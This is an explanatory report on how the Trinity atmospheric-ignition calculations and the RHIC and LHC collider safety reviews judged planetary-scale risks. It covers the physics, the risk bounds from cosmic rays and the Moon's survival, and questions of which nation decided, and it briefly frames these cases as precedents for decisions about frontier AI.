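# Atmospheric ignition and particle collider safety reviews as precedents for one nation accepting planetary risk

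## The three cases in outline

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and again before two particle colliders started up in 2000 and 2008, a small group of people had to judge whether an experiment could destroy life on Earth. The experiments were the Trinity test in New Mexico, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, on the Franco-Swiss border. All three went ahead and no catastrophe followed. They are among the few precedents for the decisions that developers and governments now face over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

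In all three cases, one party wants to do something that could gain it a weapon or a discovery, but everyone shares the risk of disaster. In this report, "planetary risk" means a chance, created by one party's act, of killing everyone or nearly everyone on Earth.

If an ordinary dangerous activity goes wrong, such as when a dam bursts, the survivors can sue the owner, and the prospect of paying them gives the owner a reason to build carefully. After a planetary catastrophe, nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages. The people who decide to take the risk would die too, which gives them a real reason to be careful, but their own lives, or even the lives of everyone in their country, are a small part of what they are risking.

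### Trinity

Two nuclear processes matter in the 1945 case. In fission, a neutron hits a heavy atomic nucleus, such as plutonium, and splits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei, and a fission bomb is this chain reaction running very fast. In fusion, two light nuclei join, which can also release energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which in a gas requires very high temperatures. A fission bomb might briefly come near those temperatures, which ordinary air never does.

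The Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The fear was that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the air further out and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Physicists on the project had calculated that heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so any burning would die out. The bomb worked and the air did not ignite. James Conant, a senior scientific administrator on the project, watched the test and wrote afterwards that the flash was so large and long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. Three weeks later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

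### The two colliders

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions around a ring and steers them into each other. Detectors around the crossing points record what flies out. At RHIC the particles were mostly ions, which are atoms without some or all of their electrons, and gold ions were among the heaviest. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026), RHIC was built mainly to melt protons and neutrons into the quarks and gluons inside them, recreating a kind of matter that last existed about a microsecond after the Big Bang.

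*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law review article on the attempts to stop the LHC in court, gives the design energy of the collider's proton collisions as 14 teraelectronvolts. That is about two millionths of a joule, far less than it takes to press a key. The worry was that concentrating this energy in so small a space might create some unfamiliar object, which would then grow. With so little energy involved, nobody was worried about an explosion like Trinity.

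That worry is older than either machine. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, traces it to the Bevalac, an accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California that began firing nuclei into fixed targets in the mid-1970s. Two theorists, Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick, had speculated in 1974 that squeezed nuclear matter might settle into a new state, possibly one more stable than ordinary matter. If it was more stable, a speck of it might sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet within seconds. A committee met in private and produced a one-page report dated May 1979, about five years after the first experiments with light nuclei. The laboratory went ahead with the upgrade to heavier nuclei and moved on to uranium two years after the report. Kapusta leaves it somewhat unclear how worried people were. He writes that nobody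 took the idea too seriously, but also that the heavier nuclei caused "considerable concern".

Kapusta describes two fears about RHIC that popular articles took up. One was a miniature black hole, a region of space whose gravity lets nothing escape. The other was a strangelet, a hypothetical small lump of matter containing many strange quarks (ordinary matter contains only up and down quarks). A stable strangelet might convert the nuclei it touched into more of itself. Physicists also considered vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. Brookhaven commissioned a review of these scenarios in 1999 and then switched the machine on. RHIC produced more than 300 trillion collisions over its lifetime, according to the local radio station WSHU's report *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026),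 and none of them did any harm.

Objectors went to court over the LHC because they feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would last and grow. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. The LHC runs in a tunnel 26.7 kilometres around and about 100 metres underground. Johnson notes that its collisions of lead nuclei would have 28 times the energy available at RHIC, so a clean record at RHIC could not show that the LHC was safe. The LHC has since run without causing a disaster. It found the Higgs boson in 2012 and, by CERN's count, more than 85 new hadrons (particles made of quarks).

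Accounts differ on when the two colliders started. RHIC's operators first tried to circulate beams in 1999, the year Kapusta gives for the start of its experiments, but collisions began in the summer of 2000. The LHC first circulated beams in September 2008 and did not collide protons until 2009. Any risk began with the collisions, because all the feared objects would come from them.

Both collider reviews relied on the cosmic-ray argument, the inference that a collision is safe because nature has produced many like it without disaster. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly protons and other atomic nuclei, that have constantly struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Some carry far more energy than any accelerator can give a particle. The argument needs some modification before it holds, because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest and its debris flies onward,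 whereas a collider can leave debris nearly standing still.

| | Trinity test | RHIC | LHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared event | Fusion spreading through the atmosphere | Strangelets, black holes, vacuum decay | Above all, a black hole that grows |
| Start | 16 July 1945 | Summer 2000 | Beams 2008, collisions 2009 |
| Body in charge | US Army's Manhattan Project, with British partners | Brookhaven, a US Department of Energy laboratory | CERN, an organisation of states |
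| Outcome | Bomb worked, no ignition | Over 300 trillion collisions, no disaster; closed February 2026 | Higgs boson, no disaster; off for upgrade since June 2026 |

### How far each was one nation's decision

Of the three cases, Trinity comes closest to one nation accepting a planetary risk. The US government paid for most of the work, kept it secret and expected to own the result. However, Britain was a junior partner, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Almost every other government was outside the arrangement.

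RHIC is an imperfect example of one nation accepting planetary risk, because its benefits spread across borders in a way that the bomb's did not. It belonged to a single government's laboratory, and the US Department of Energy provided most of the money. But Japan's RIKEN institute made considerable contributions to the machine, scientists from around the world worked on it, and the results appeared in more than 650 publications that any physicist could use. A country that builds a collider gives away much of the advantage that it would try to keep for itself if it built a weapon.

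The LHC is the poorest fit because it is better seen as a group of nations, rather than one, accepting a risk on behalf of a much larger number of non-members. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, and Johnson writes that its Council gives each member state one vote and settles most questions by simple majority. When he wrote in 2009, it had 20 member states, and the United States was only an observer. Some 170 other members of the United Nations had no vote on the Council, although a growing black hole would have endangered them too.

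### The machines in late 2026

Neither collider is running. RHIC's last beams, of oxygen ions, collided on 6 February 2026 during a closing ceremony, which Scientific American's *The last great U.S. particle collider is no more* (2026) covered. Brookhaven is now dismantling the machine to make room for the Electron-Ion Collider, which will collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Transformation of RHIC to EIC Begins* says that removing some 6,500 major components will take about six years, and that the tunnel and one of the two rings will stay for the new machine. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First RHIC Cryostat Removed* reports that workers lifted out the first cryostat, a vessel that keeps the magnets close to absolute zero, in early June. By November, work to decommission and remove STAR, a detector in place since the first collisions, was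 under way, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Engineering the Teamwork Behind Big Science* (2026). Physics Today's *A collider conversion* (2026) puts the cost of the new collider at $2.8 billion and the start of its scientific work in the mid-2030s.

CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for a rebuild. Both CERN and Conover (2026), in *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*, give 2030 as the planned restart. The rebuilt machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, will have up to ten times the luminosity of the original design, meaning it can produce up to ten times as many collisions in a given time. Any safety argument that limits the chance of disaster per collision will therefore have to cover many more collisions.

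### Bounds, estimates and expected deaths

Much of the later argument about the colliders depends on the difference between a risk estimate and a risk bound, which are easy to confuse. A risk estimate is a statement of how probable a harm is, whereas a risk bound is the highest probability the evidence allows. The true probability may be far below the bound, or zero.

Suppose 1,000 lorries have crossed a new bridge and it still stands. If the chance of collapse were 3 in 1,000 at each crossing, the bridge would survive 1,000 crossings only about 5% of the time. So an engineer who knows nothing else about the bridge can say, with reasonable confidence, that the chance per crossing is below 3 in 1,000. This upper bound is loose because 1,000 crossings are not very many. The engineer can't conclude that the bridge will probably fall within the next few hundred crossings, since a perfectly sound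 bridge would have the same record.

A collider has no operating record before switch-on, when evidence of its safety is most needed. Afterwards, the record is unreliable because anyone still alive to check it will find no disasters, however large the risk was. Cosmic rays appealed to the reviewers because they provided a long existing record.

Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The physicist Adrian Kent applied this measure to the colliders. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, took a bound that one group of physicists had put on the strangelet risk, 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. With about 6 billion people alive, the line of arithmetic is:

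2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent objects that bounds of this size do not establish that the risk is small. A probability of 1 in 50 million sounds negligible, yet it could mean 120 expected deaths, which a safety regulator would probably want to know about. For another group's most conservative bound, he calculates 60,000 expected deaths, which implies a maximum probability of 1 in 100,000.

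Because the inputs are upper bounds, the results are too. Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths is the highest consistent with the evidence, and a physicist who thought strangelets impossible could accept his arithmetic and still put the real figure at zero. A bound that looks too high shows that the evidence is thin, not that the machine is dangerous. The figure is a probability-weighted average of two possible outcomes, no deaths or billions. Expected deaths are a useful measure because they put a remote catastrophe on the same scale as hazards that kill a few people every year. However, they count only people alive at the time and give no weight to the generations that would never be born.

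In their 1946 report on atmospheric ignition, Los Alamos physicists compared the energy that heated air would lose with the energy that fusion in it would release. They gave no numerical probability of ignition, so the expected number of deaths cannot be calculated from their report.

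## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller's report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, catalogued by Los Alamos as LA-602, dates from 1946, at least eight months after the Trinity test. *Don't Worry* dates it to April and other references to 14 August. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly present it as the calculation used to clear the test. *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, for example, dates it to six months before the explosion. LA-602 is still the most detailed public version of the Los Alamos argument, and the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

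### The question at Berkeley

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. Hans Bethe, Teller and Konopinski were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). They were studying what became the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022). Teller noticed that the explosion's heat would also reach the surrounding air and water.

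Bethe described what happened next in a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller suggested that two nitrogen nuclei might collide and become oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe meanwhile calculated that two nitrogen nuclei were "incredibly unlikely" to penetrate each other. Teller was quickly convinced. According to Ord, the new calculations showed that a runaway reaction had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were very conservative.

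The theorists also overestimated how easily fusion could be started. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but they later found this very difficult. Nitrogen is much harder to ignite than deuterium. A deuterium nucleus carries one unit of positive charge and a nitrogen nucleus carries seven, so at a given distance two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly.

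Teller's worry about fusion is sometimes confused with an older fear, from before the Manhattan Project, that fission might run out of control and spread through ordinary matter. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg a question of this kind and remembered getting no final answer. Air contains practically no nuclei heavy enough for fission to spread this way.

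### The energy that fusion could supply

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assessed the danger using a "safety factor", the ratio of energy lost to energy released in the heated air. If this ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Air is mostly nitrogen, and its other common nuclei, oxygen and carbon, are more stable and would yield comparatively little energy. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form silicon and a gamma ray, aluminium and a proton, magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), or the oxygen and carbon that Teller had first proposed. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* sets the silicon reaction aside because such captures are always rare and the gamma ray would carry its energy away. It then credits every fusion with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the reaction that makes an alpha particle. Ordinary chemical burning releases about one electronvolt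 per atom.

They also needed a cross section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Physicists measure it in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen on nitrogen, so they took the full geometric size of the two nuclei, about 2 barns, and assumed that every pair that touched would fuse. One version of the calculation used this value at all energies, as if the nuclei did not repel each other electrically. The other used it only for pairs with enough energy to overcome the repulsion, roughly 9 MeV. For slower pairs, it used the much smaller probability, worked out by George Gamow, that quantum mechanics allows nuclei to leak through this electrical barrier. Their stated policy was "exaggerating the dangers" wherever the knowledge was uncertain.

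These inputs give a rate of heating. In the version with a constant cross section, each nitrogen nucleus contributes

½ × (nuclei per cubic centimetre) × (cross section) × (average relative speed) × 17.7 MeV

where the half avoids counting each colliding pair twice. Air has about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre. Nuclear physicists quote temperatures as energies, and at a temperature of 1 MeV, or 11.6 billion degrees, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 5,900 kilometres per second. The product is 0.42 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus. Speed grows with the square root of temperature and so does this rate, which makes it about 1.3 MeV per microsecond at 10 MeV.

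"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers other reactions. Hydrogen nuclei, which are single protons, can react with nitrogen. Air normally contains little hydrogen, but an explosion over the sea could raise clouds of steam. The paper estimates the cross section for protons at about 1 barn, half of what it had already allowed for nitrogen, so steam would not make matters worse. The debris of one fusion might also react with fresh nitrogen. Experimenters had measured the cross section for neutrons reacting with nitrogen, and even its peaks were about an eighth of a barn.

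### The energy that electrons radiate away

At these temperatures, atoms separate into bare nuclei and free electrons. Fast nuclei collide with the electrons and pass energy to them. When a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron emits a photon, a packet of light or X-rays, in a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is very transparent to these photons, so the energy escapes. Even a fireball large enough to trap them would not stay hot, because filling it with radiation at such a temperature takes far more energy than all the fusion inside it could release.

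Here too the authors chose an assumption that made ignition seem more likely, namely that all the fusion energy goes first into the nuclei. This keeps the nuclei hot and the electrons relatively cool, and cooler electrons radiate less. For each nuclear temperature, they found the electron temperature at which electrons would gain energy from the nuclei as fast as they radiated it. From this they calculated the rate of energy loss, which they divided by the rate of heating from fusion.

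At the lower temperatures, the repulsion between nuclei makes fusion so rare that the energy losses are thousands of times larger than the gains. As the air gets hotter, fusion increases much faster than radiation, so the safety factor drops, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls this drop the "only disquieting feature" of the result.

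A 60% margin is small for a calculation that relies on a guess, and the 2-barn cross section was a guess. If the true value had been above 3.2 barns, and everything else in the calculation exactly right, fusion at that temperature would have produced energy faster than the air lost it. But 2 barns was already about as large as the size of the nuclei allowed, and the authors had assumed that every fusion released as much energy as an unusually energetic reaction. Measurements in the 1970s indicate that the real cross section probably never reaches 1 barn, which would at least double the lowest safety factor. None of this data existed in 1946, and the authors asked for a better experimental value.

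The low figure of 1.6 also applies to air at about 116 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, lower by a factor of more than 100,000. The figure is the smallest margin at any temperature, including temperatures that no bomb could produce, so it is not the margin by which the world survived Trinity.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

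Heating a small pocket of air to 10 MeV would not start a self-sustaining reaction, because the alpha particles from each fusion would escape and deposit their energy in the cold air outside. On the report's assumptions, an alpha particle travels about 57 metres through such hot air before giving up its energy, so the smallest region that could sustain the reaction is a sphere of about that radius.

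Such a sphere holds about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. At a temperature of 10 MeV the average nucleus has an energy of one and a half times that, or 15 MeV:

4 × 10³¹ nuclei × 15 MeV = 6 × 10³² MeV

The electrons are much cooler, but there are seven times as many of them, and they bring the total to roughly 7.5 × 10³² MeV. Fission releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV per kilogram of material:

7.5 × 10³² ÷ 5 × 10²⁶ = 1.5 × 10⁶ kilograms

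That is 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, assuming that every nucleus splits and that all the energy goes into heating this one sphere of air. The paper estimates that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes. The Trinity bomb exploded with the force of about 25,000 tons of TNT, equivalent to splitting a little over one kilogram of plutonium, or about one hundred-millionth of the requirement.

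The paper also considers a case that needs a much smaller fireball. If the fusions produced only oxygen and carbon, the fragments would carry more charge than alpha particles and would stop sooner, within about 7 metres. A sphere of that radius has about 1/540 of the volume used in the main calculation. By the same arithmetic, such a fireball would take nearly 3 tonnes of fissile material at perfect efficiency, or about 280 tonnes at 1%, which is still some 200,000 times the mass that fissioned at Trinity. This reaction also has a higher safety factor because it releases only about 10 MeV, compared with 17.7 MeV in the main calculation.

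Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more concerned about the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built. A fission bomb loses much of its energy as radiation before it can heat the air, because heavy, highly charged nuclei make electrons radiate strongly. Deuterium nuclei, with a single charge, don't do this, so a deuterium bomb would leave more of its energy in fast particles. Even so, the three physicists concluded that a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres to be dangerous, far larger than any then under consideration.

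### Why a bigger fireball burns no better

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" describes Compton scattering as a safeguard even if someone one day built a bomb that big. The effect is named after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer had gone to see. A photon loses energy when it hits a slow electron, but it usually gains energy when it hits a very hot one, which cools the electron.

A photon can travel roughly 40 metres through air of normal density before it hits an electron. Most photons therefore leave a small fireball without a collision. In a much larger fireball, each photon collides several times and gains energy from the electrons each time. The electrons then draw more energy from the nuclei, which slows fusion, so the losses grow as the fireball grows. The paper calculates that these collisions, known as Compton scattering, would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres,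 a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

To ignite the air, a bomb's fireball must therefore be large enough to stop the alpha particles, but any increase in its size makes the radiation losses worse. The case against ignition is stronger than the figure of 1.6 indicates, because that figure includes only bremsstrahlung.

### What the report left open

LA-602 is more cautious on its last page than in its abstract. It states in the abstract that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air "impossible", but concludes only that its arguments make it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to propagate, and that unlimited propagation is even less likely.

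"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" modelled the spreading fire as a simple flat wave. It allowed a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself", but did not describe one. A neglected reaction did later triple the yield of a bomb, in the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The paper also warned that even a fire that stopped within a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide, because of the shock through the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air. It called further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

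It is debatable how much weight these sentences deserve. Scientists often end a paper by asking for more research, and the 100-million-fold energy shortfall does not depend on the uncertain cross section. Only a very strange mode of burning could close a gap that large. The caveats matter more for the future bombs considered in the paper, because the argument about those bombs depended on the safety factor and on Compton scattering.

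### What the physicists had in July 1945

Apparently no one has found the calculation as it stood on the day of the Trinity test, so historians have to reconstruct it from a few traces.

Konopinski and Teller are supposed to have written a report in 1943, but it is known only from references to it. Bethe also told Horgan in an interview that Teller put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers", and that the matter was absolutely clear before the test. Bethe headed the laboratory's theoretical division, so he was in a position to know, but he was speaking more than 45 years later, and one of those papers may well have been LA-602 itself. He said that on the day of the test he worried about the initiator, a component he had helped to design, and that the thought of setting fire to the atmosphere never occurred to him.

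The Manhattan District History, the project's official internal record, describes the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere as "assured by science and common sense", because the electrical forces between nuclei are among the best understood in physics. It also includes the caveat that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remains. The passage essentially repeats the results in LA-602, so it is weak evidence of what anyone had calculated by July 1945.

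Teller's letter to Enrico Fermi of 31 October 1945 is the most revealing evidence, because he wrote it only three and a half months after the test. Answering questions about the hydrogen bomb, he assured Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of its igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller badly wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the old uncertainty look larger and the new one smaller. Still, it would be odd to volunteer this if the 1945 calculation had been as complete as the 1946 one.

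The physicists had raised the question three years before the test, had gone over it at least twice, and had reached a negative answer that the leading theorists believed. It is unclear from the public record whether they had a safety factor of 1.6, the 57-metre sphere or the Compton argument in July 1945. Wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking their work, as Ord points out. No surviving calculation supports Arthur Compton's much-quoted figure of "three in a million".

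### Bethe's public argument

Bethe gave the first public explanation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of 15 March 1946. The US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs against ships, including one explosion under water, and scientists were writing to ask whether the sea might ignite. The Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman was among those who protested. Bethe's argument was simpler than the one in LA-602 and required no secret data.

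He started with the bomb, whose firing mechanism, neutron reflector and other inert parts weigh many times more than the active material. These parts absorb heat, so the surroundings reach only about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Fusion depends very strongly on temperature, so nuclei near a bomb must react less often than the same nuclei in a star.

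Stars burn very slowly. Bethe considered the reaction between protons and carbon, one of the most important in normal stars. At 20 million degrees, this reaction would take several million years to use up the carbon in the sun, at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Two protons can also fuse directly, but that would take billions of years to consume a star's hydrogen, at least 10¹⁷ times too slow. Deuterium reacts much more readily, but even pure deuterium would fall far short of sustaining a chain reaction at that temperature, and water contains very little of it.

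Many of Bethe's correspondents had asked why stars burn if air and water cannot. Bethe answered that radiation escapes from a star only with great difficulty. The sun's temperature falls gradually from its centre to its surface, and energy takes so long to get out that even feeble fusion can replace it. A bomb heats a tiny volume surrounded by cold matter, and radiation carries the heat off almost at once. Bethe calculated that at 20 million degrees, the most probable reactions would produce heat at least 10²⁶ times more slowly than it was lost. At a million degrees the shortfall would be much greater.

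Bethe's 10²⁶ and LA-602's 1.6 are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about reaction rates and temperature. Bethe used realistic rates at temperatures somewhat above what a bomb could produce in its surroundings. LA-602 uses invented, inflated rates at a temperature thousands of times higher than his. Bethe's figure is therefore the relevant one for the bombs of 1945 and 1946.

He also answered the objection that this stretched existing knowledge too far. He replied that the energies involved were lower than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, and that physicists could extrapolate down to them with standard quantum mechanics, which experiments on light nuclei had always confirmed. The main danger was a resonance, a particular energy at which a reaction suddenly becomes much more likely. He said that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the result many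 powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

Bethe also used stars as evidence. The elements in air and water are abundant in stars too, and if they could react violently at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, the stars would have burned them up already. The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of RHIC and the LHC later took the same form. Bethe noted that astronomers' ideas of the temperature inside a star were themselves partly theoretical, so this evidence could only support the calculation. He also limited his conclusion to existing and planned bombs. He expected any conceivable improvement to be safe as well, but thought a detailed study of the particular design was essential before anyone tested it.

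### Weaver and Wood in 1979

Later, more powerful bombs did not ignite the atmosphere. The largest ever exploded, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba of 1961, was 1,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs combined, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. When an article by the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the fear in 1975 and drew a rebuttal from Bethe, the US government asked its second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, to look again. In a classified reply quoted by Inside Science, the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, wrote that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown ignition to be completely impossible, even with unrealistically powerful weapons.

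Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a full treatment in *Physical Review A* in 1979. They took up a more general question than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who had asked whether the air would burn. Weaver and Wood worked out the conditions under which any planet's air or oceans would burn, then compared them with conditions on Earth. They analysed a flat layer of fluid, which is a reasonable approximation of a small region of an ocean or atmosphere, and looked for a detonation wave that could travel through it indefinitely. They distinguished waves in which the matter and the radiation passing through it are at about the same temperature from waves in which the matter is much hotter than the radiation, as in LA-602.

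Weaver and Wood found that nitrogen fusion could never sustain a travelling wave. The oceans came closer because they contain deuterium. Weaver and Wood found that seawater could carry a detonation if it both had about twenty times as much deuterium as it does (one part in 300 instead of one in 6,000) and was set off with an energy of about 20 million megatons of TNT, which they called "fantastic". That is 200,000 times the 100 megatons that Soviet designers originally planned for the Tsar Bomba.

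The asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs released a comparable amount of energy, an estimated 120 million megatons, although at far lower temperatures than a nuclear explosion. No bomb could supply the trigger, but a natural event perhaps could. That makes the shortage of deuterium the more reassuring of the two conditions, since no weapon design could change it. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could undergo a spreading nuclear detonation "under any circumstances".

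Wood and his co-author both worked at a weapons laboratory, and Wood was a protégé of Teller's. But 34 years after the test, they published their equations in an open journal, where any physicist could check them.

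## How the RHIC and LHC reviews used cosmic rays to bound the risk

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which nuclei air contains, so they could assume a deliberately high rate for each reaction and check whether the fire would still die out. The physicists who reviewed RHIC and the LHC had no such rates to overestimate, because nobody knows whether strangelets exist or what would set off vacuum decay. They looked instead for places in nature where similar collisions had already happened. According to Kapusta, the Bevalac committee of 1979 had also used observational arguments.

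As with the lorries on the bridge, if N natural collisions have happened without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is at most roughly 1/N. A collider that makes n collisions therefore carries a total risk of at most about n/N. (The bridge example used the more cautious 3/N, but a factor of three hardly matters next to the other uncertainties.) The main difficulty is deciding which natural collisions are similar enough to count.

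Cosmic rays can easily produce collisions as violent as those in the colliders. They need far more energy than a collider beam to do so, because most of their energy goes into carrying the debris forward. RHIC gave each nucleon (a proton or neutron) in its gold beams 100 GeV, or 100 billion electronvolts. A cosmic-ray nucleus needs about 20,000 GeV per nucleon to match that, and a cosmic-ray proton needs about 10⁸ GeV to match the design energy of the LHC. Observers have recorded cosmic rays of about 10¹¹ GeV. Most of the disputes were about the speed of the debris, which is much harder to match.

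### Vacuum decay

Physicists think empty space might exist in several states, as water can be liquid or ice. Vacuum decay might begin if a violent enough disturbance created a small bubble of a lower-energy state. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a collider could cause such a disturbance. They estimated how often cosmic rays had collided with each other inside our past light cone, the region of space and time from which a bubble could have reached us by now.

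Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, updated this estimate for Brookhaven. They put the number of past collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, at about 10⁴⁷. RHIC itself, running at its design rate for six months a year over ten years, would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei. The risk bound for the whole ten years is therefore

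2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Gold is heavier than iron and might conceivably be more dangerous. It is also much rarer. In cosmic rays, nuclei as heavy as gold are about one hundred-thousandth as common as iron, and both partners in the collision have to be heavy, so the number of natural collisions falls by a factor of 10¹⁰. That weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. (The reviewers' formula also contains a correction for nuclear mass, which they leave out at this step. Including it would raise the bound about thirtyfold, which changes nothing of importance.)

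Of the three fears, the cosmic-ray argument works best for vacuum decay, because a bubble would spread whether it started in fast-moving debris or at rest. Hut and Rees also counted collisions between protons and found that even those above 10⁸ TeV had happened many times. That energy is about seven million times the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV, so the same count covers the LHC and any collider proposed since. The argument's main weakness is that nobody could have survived a vacuum decay here to record it, a bias that the next section discusses.

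### The four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

Most of the RHIC review dealt with strangelets, hypothetical lumps of up, down and strange quarks. Arnold Bodmer proposed the idea behind them in 1971, and Edward Witten revived it in 1984. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same quantum state, so packing many quarks together forces some of them into higher-energy states. Adding strange quarks makes more low-energy states available, which lowers the total energy, but strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, which raises it. In principle, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the forces between quarks, determines which effect is larger, but nobody can yet calculate the answer reliably. Ordinary nuclei would survive in either case, because many quarks would have to turn strange at the same moment for them to convert.

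Busza and colleagues listed four conditions, all of which would have to hold before a collider could make a dangerous strangelet:

1. Strange matter must be stable in bulk without the pressure found inside a neutron star. Rough calculations make this unlikely but possible. Experimenters have searched ordinary matter for strangelets, which would look like absurdly heavy isotopes (nitrogen with a mass of 100, say, instead of 14), and have found none.
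2. Very small lumps must last long enough to come to rest in matter. Two gold nuclei contain fewer than 400 nucleons between them, and a collision could at most turn a few of those into a strangelet. Surface effects, like those that make light nuclei less stable than iron, should make such small lumps fall apart.
3. A collision between heavy nuclei must be able to make one. The debris of such a collision is far too hot for a fragile object to form easily, and earlier experiments at lower energies had offered better conditions and produced nothing.
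4. The stable form must have a negative electric charge. Strange matter should contain slightly fewer strange quarks than up or down quarks, because they are heavier, and this shortage leaves it positive.

Whether a strangelet would be dangerous depends on the sign of its charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit in the surrounding material like an unusual atom, because electrical repulsion would keep it apart from ordinary nuclei. For a large strangelet with a charge of six, the reviewers calculated that fusion with hydrogen at room temperature would happen at a rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb part of it, which would make it briefly positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and attract another nucleus.

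*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how this process would end. Once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would be too heavy for solid matter to support and would sink to the centre of the Earth. If nothing stopped the process, the planet would become a ball of strange matter roughly 100 metres in radius.

The conditions also conflict with each other. A stronger force between quarks can give strange matter a negative charge, but it also loosens the binding, so a theory adjusted to produce negative strangelets tends to make strange matter unstable. The conditions are therefore less likely to all be met than if they were independent. But all four judgements rest on approximate versions of QCD, and the reviewers did not estimate a probability for any of them. They thought the theory was enough on its own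 to clear RHIC, but they also looked for a test in nature.

### What the Moon's survival rules out

The Moon has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron, so iron nuclei in cosmic rays have been striking iron there for about 5 billion years, whereas on Earth they mostly hit nitrogen and oxygen. Busza and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ of these iron collisions had happened at 10 GeV per nucleon or more, roughly the energy of the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older Brookhaven accelerator. They thought strangelets were more likely to form at this energy than at RHIC's, because slower nuclei stop each other more completely and leave denser matter. Counting only collisions that match RHIC's energy reduces the total to about 2 × 10²².

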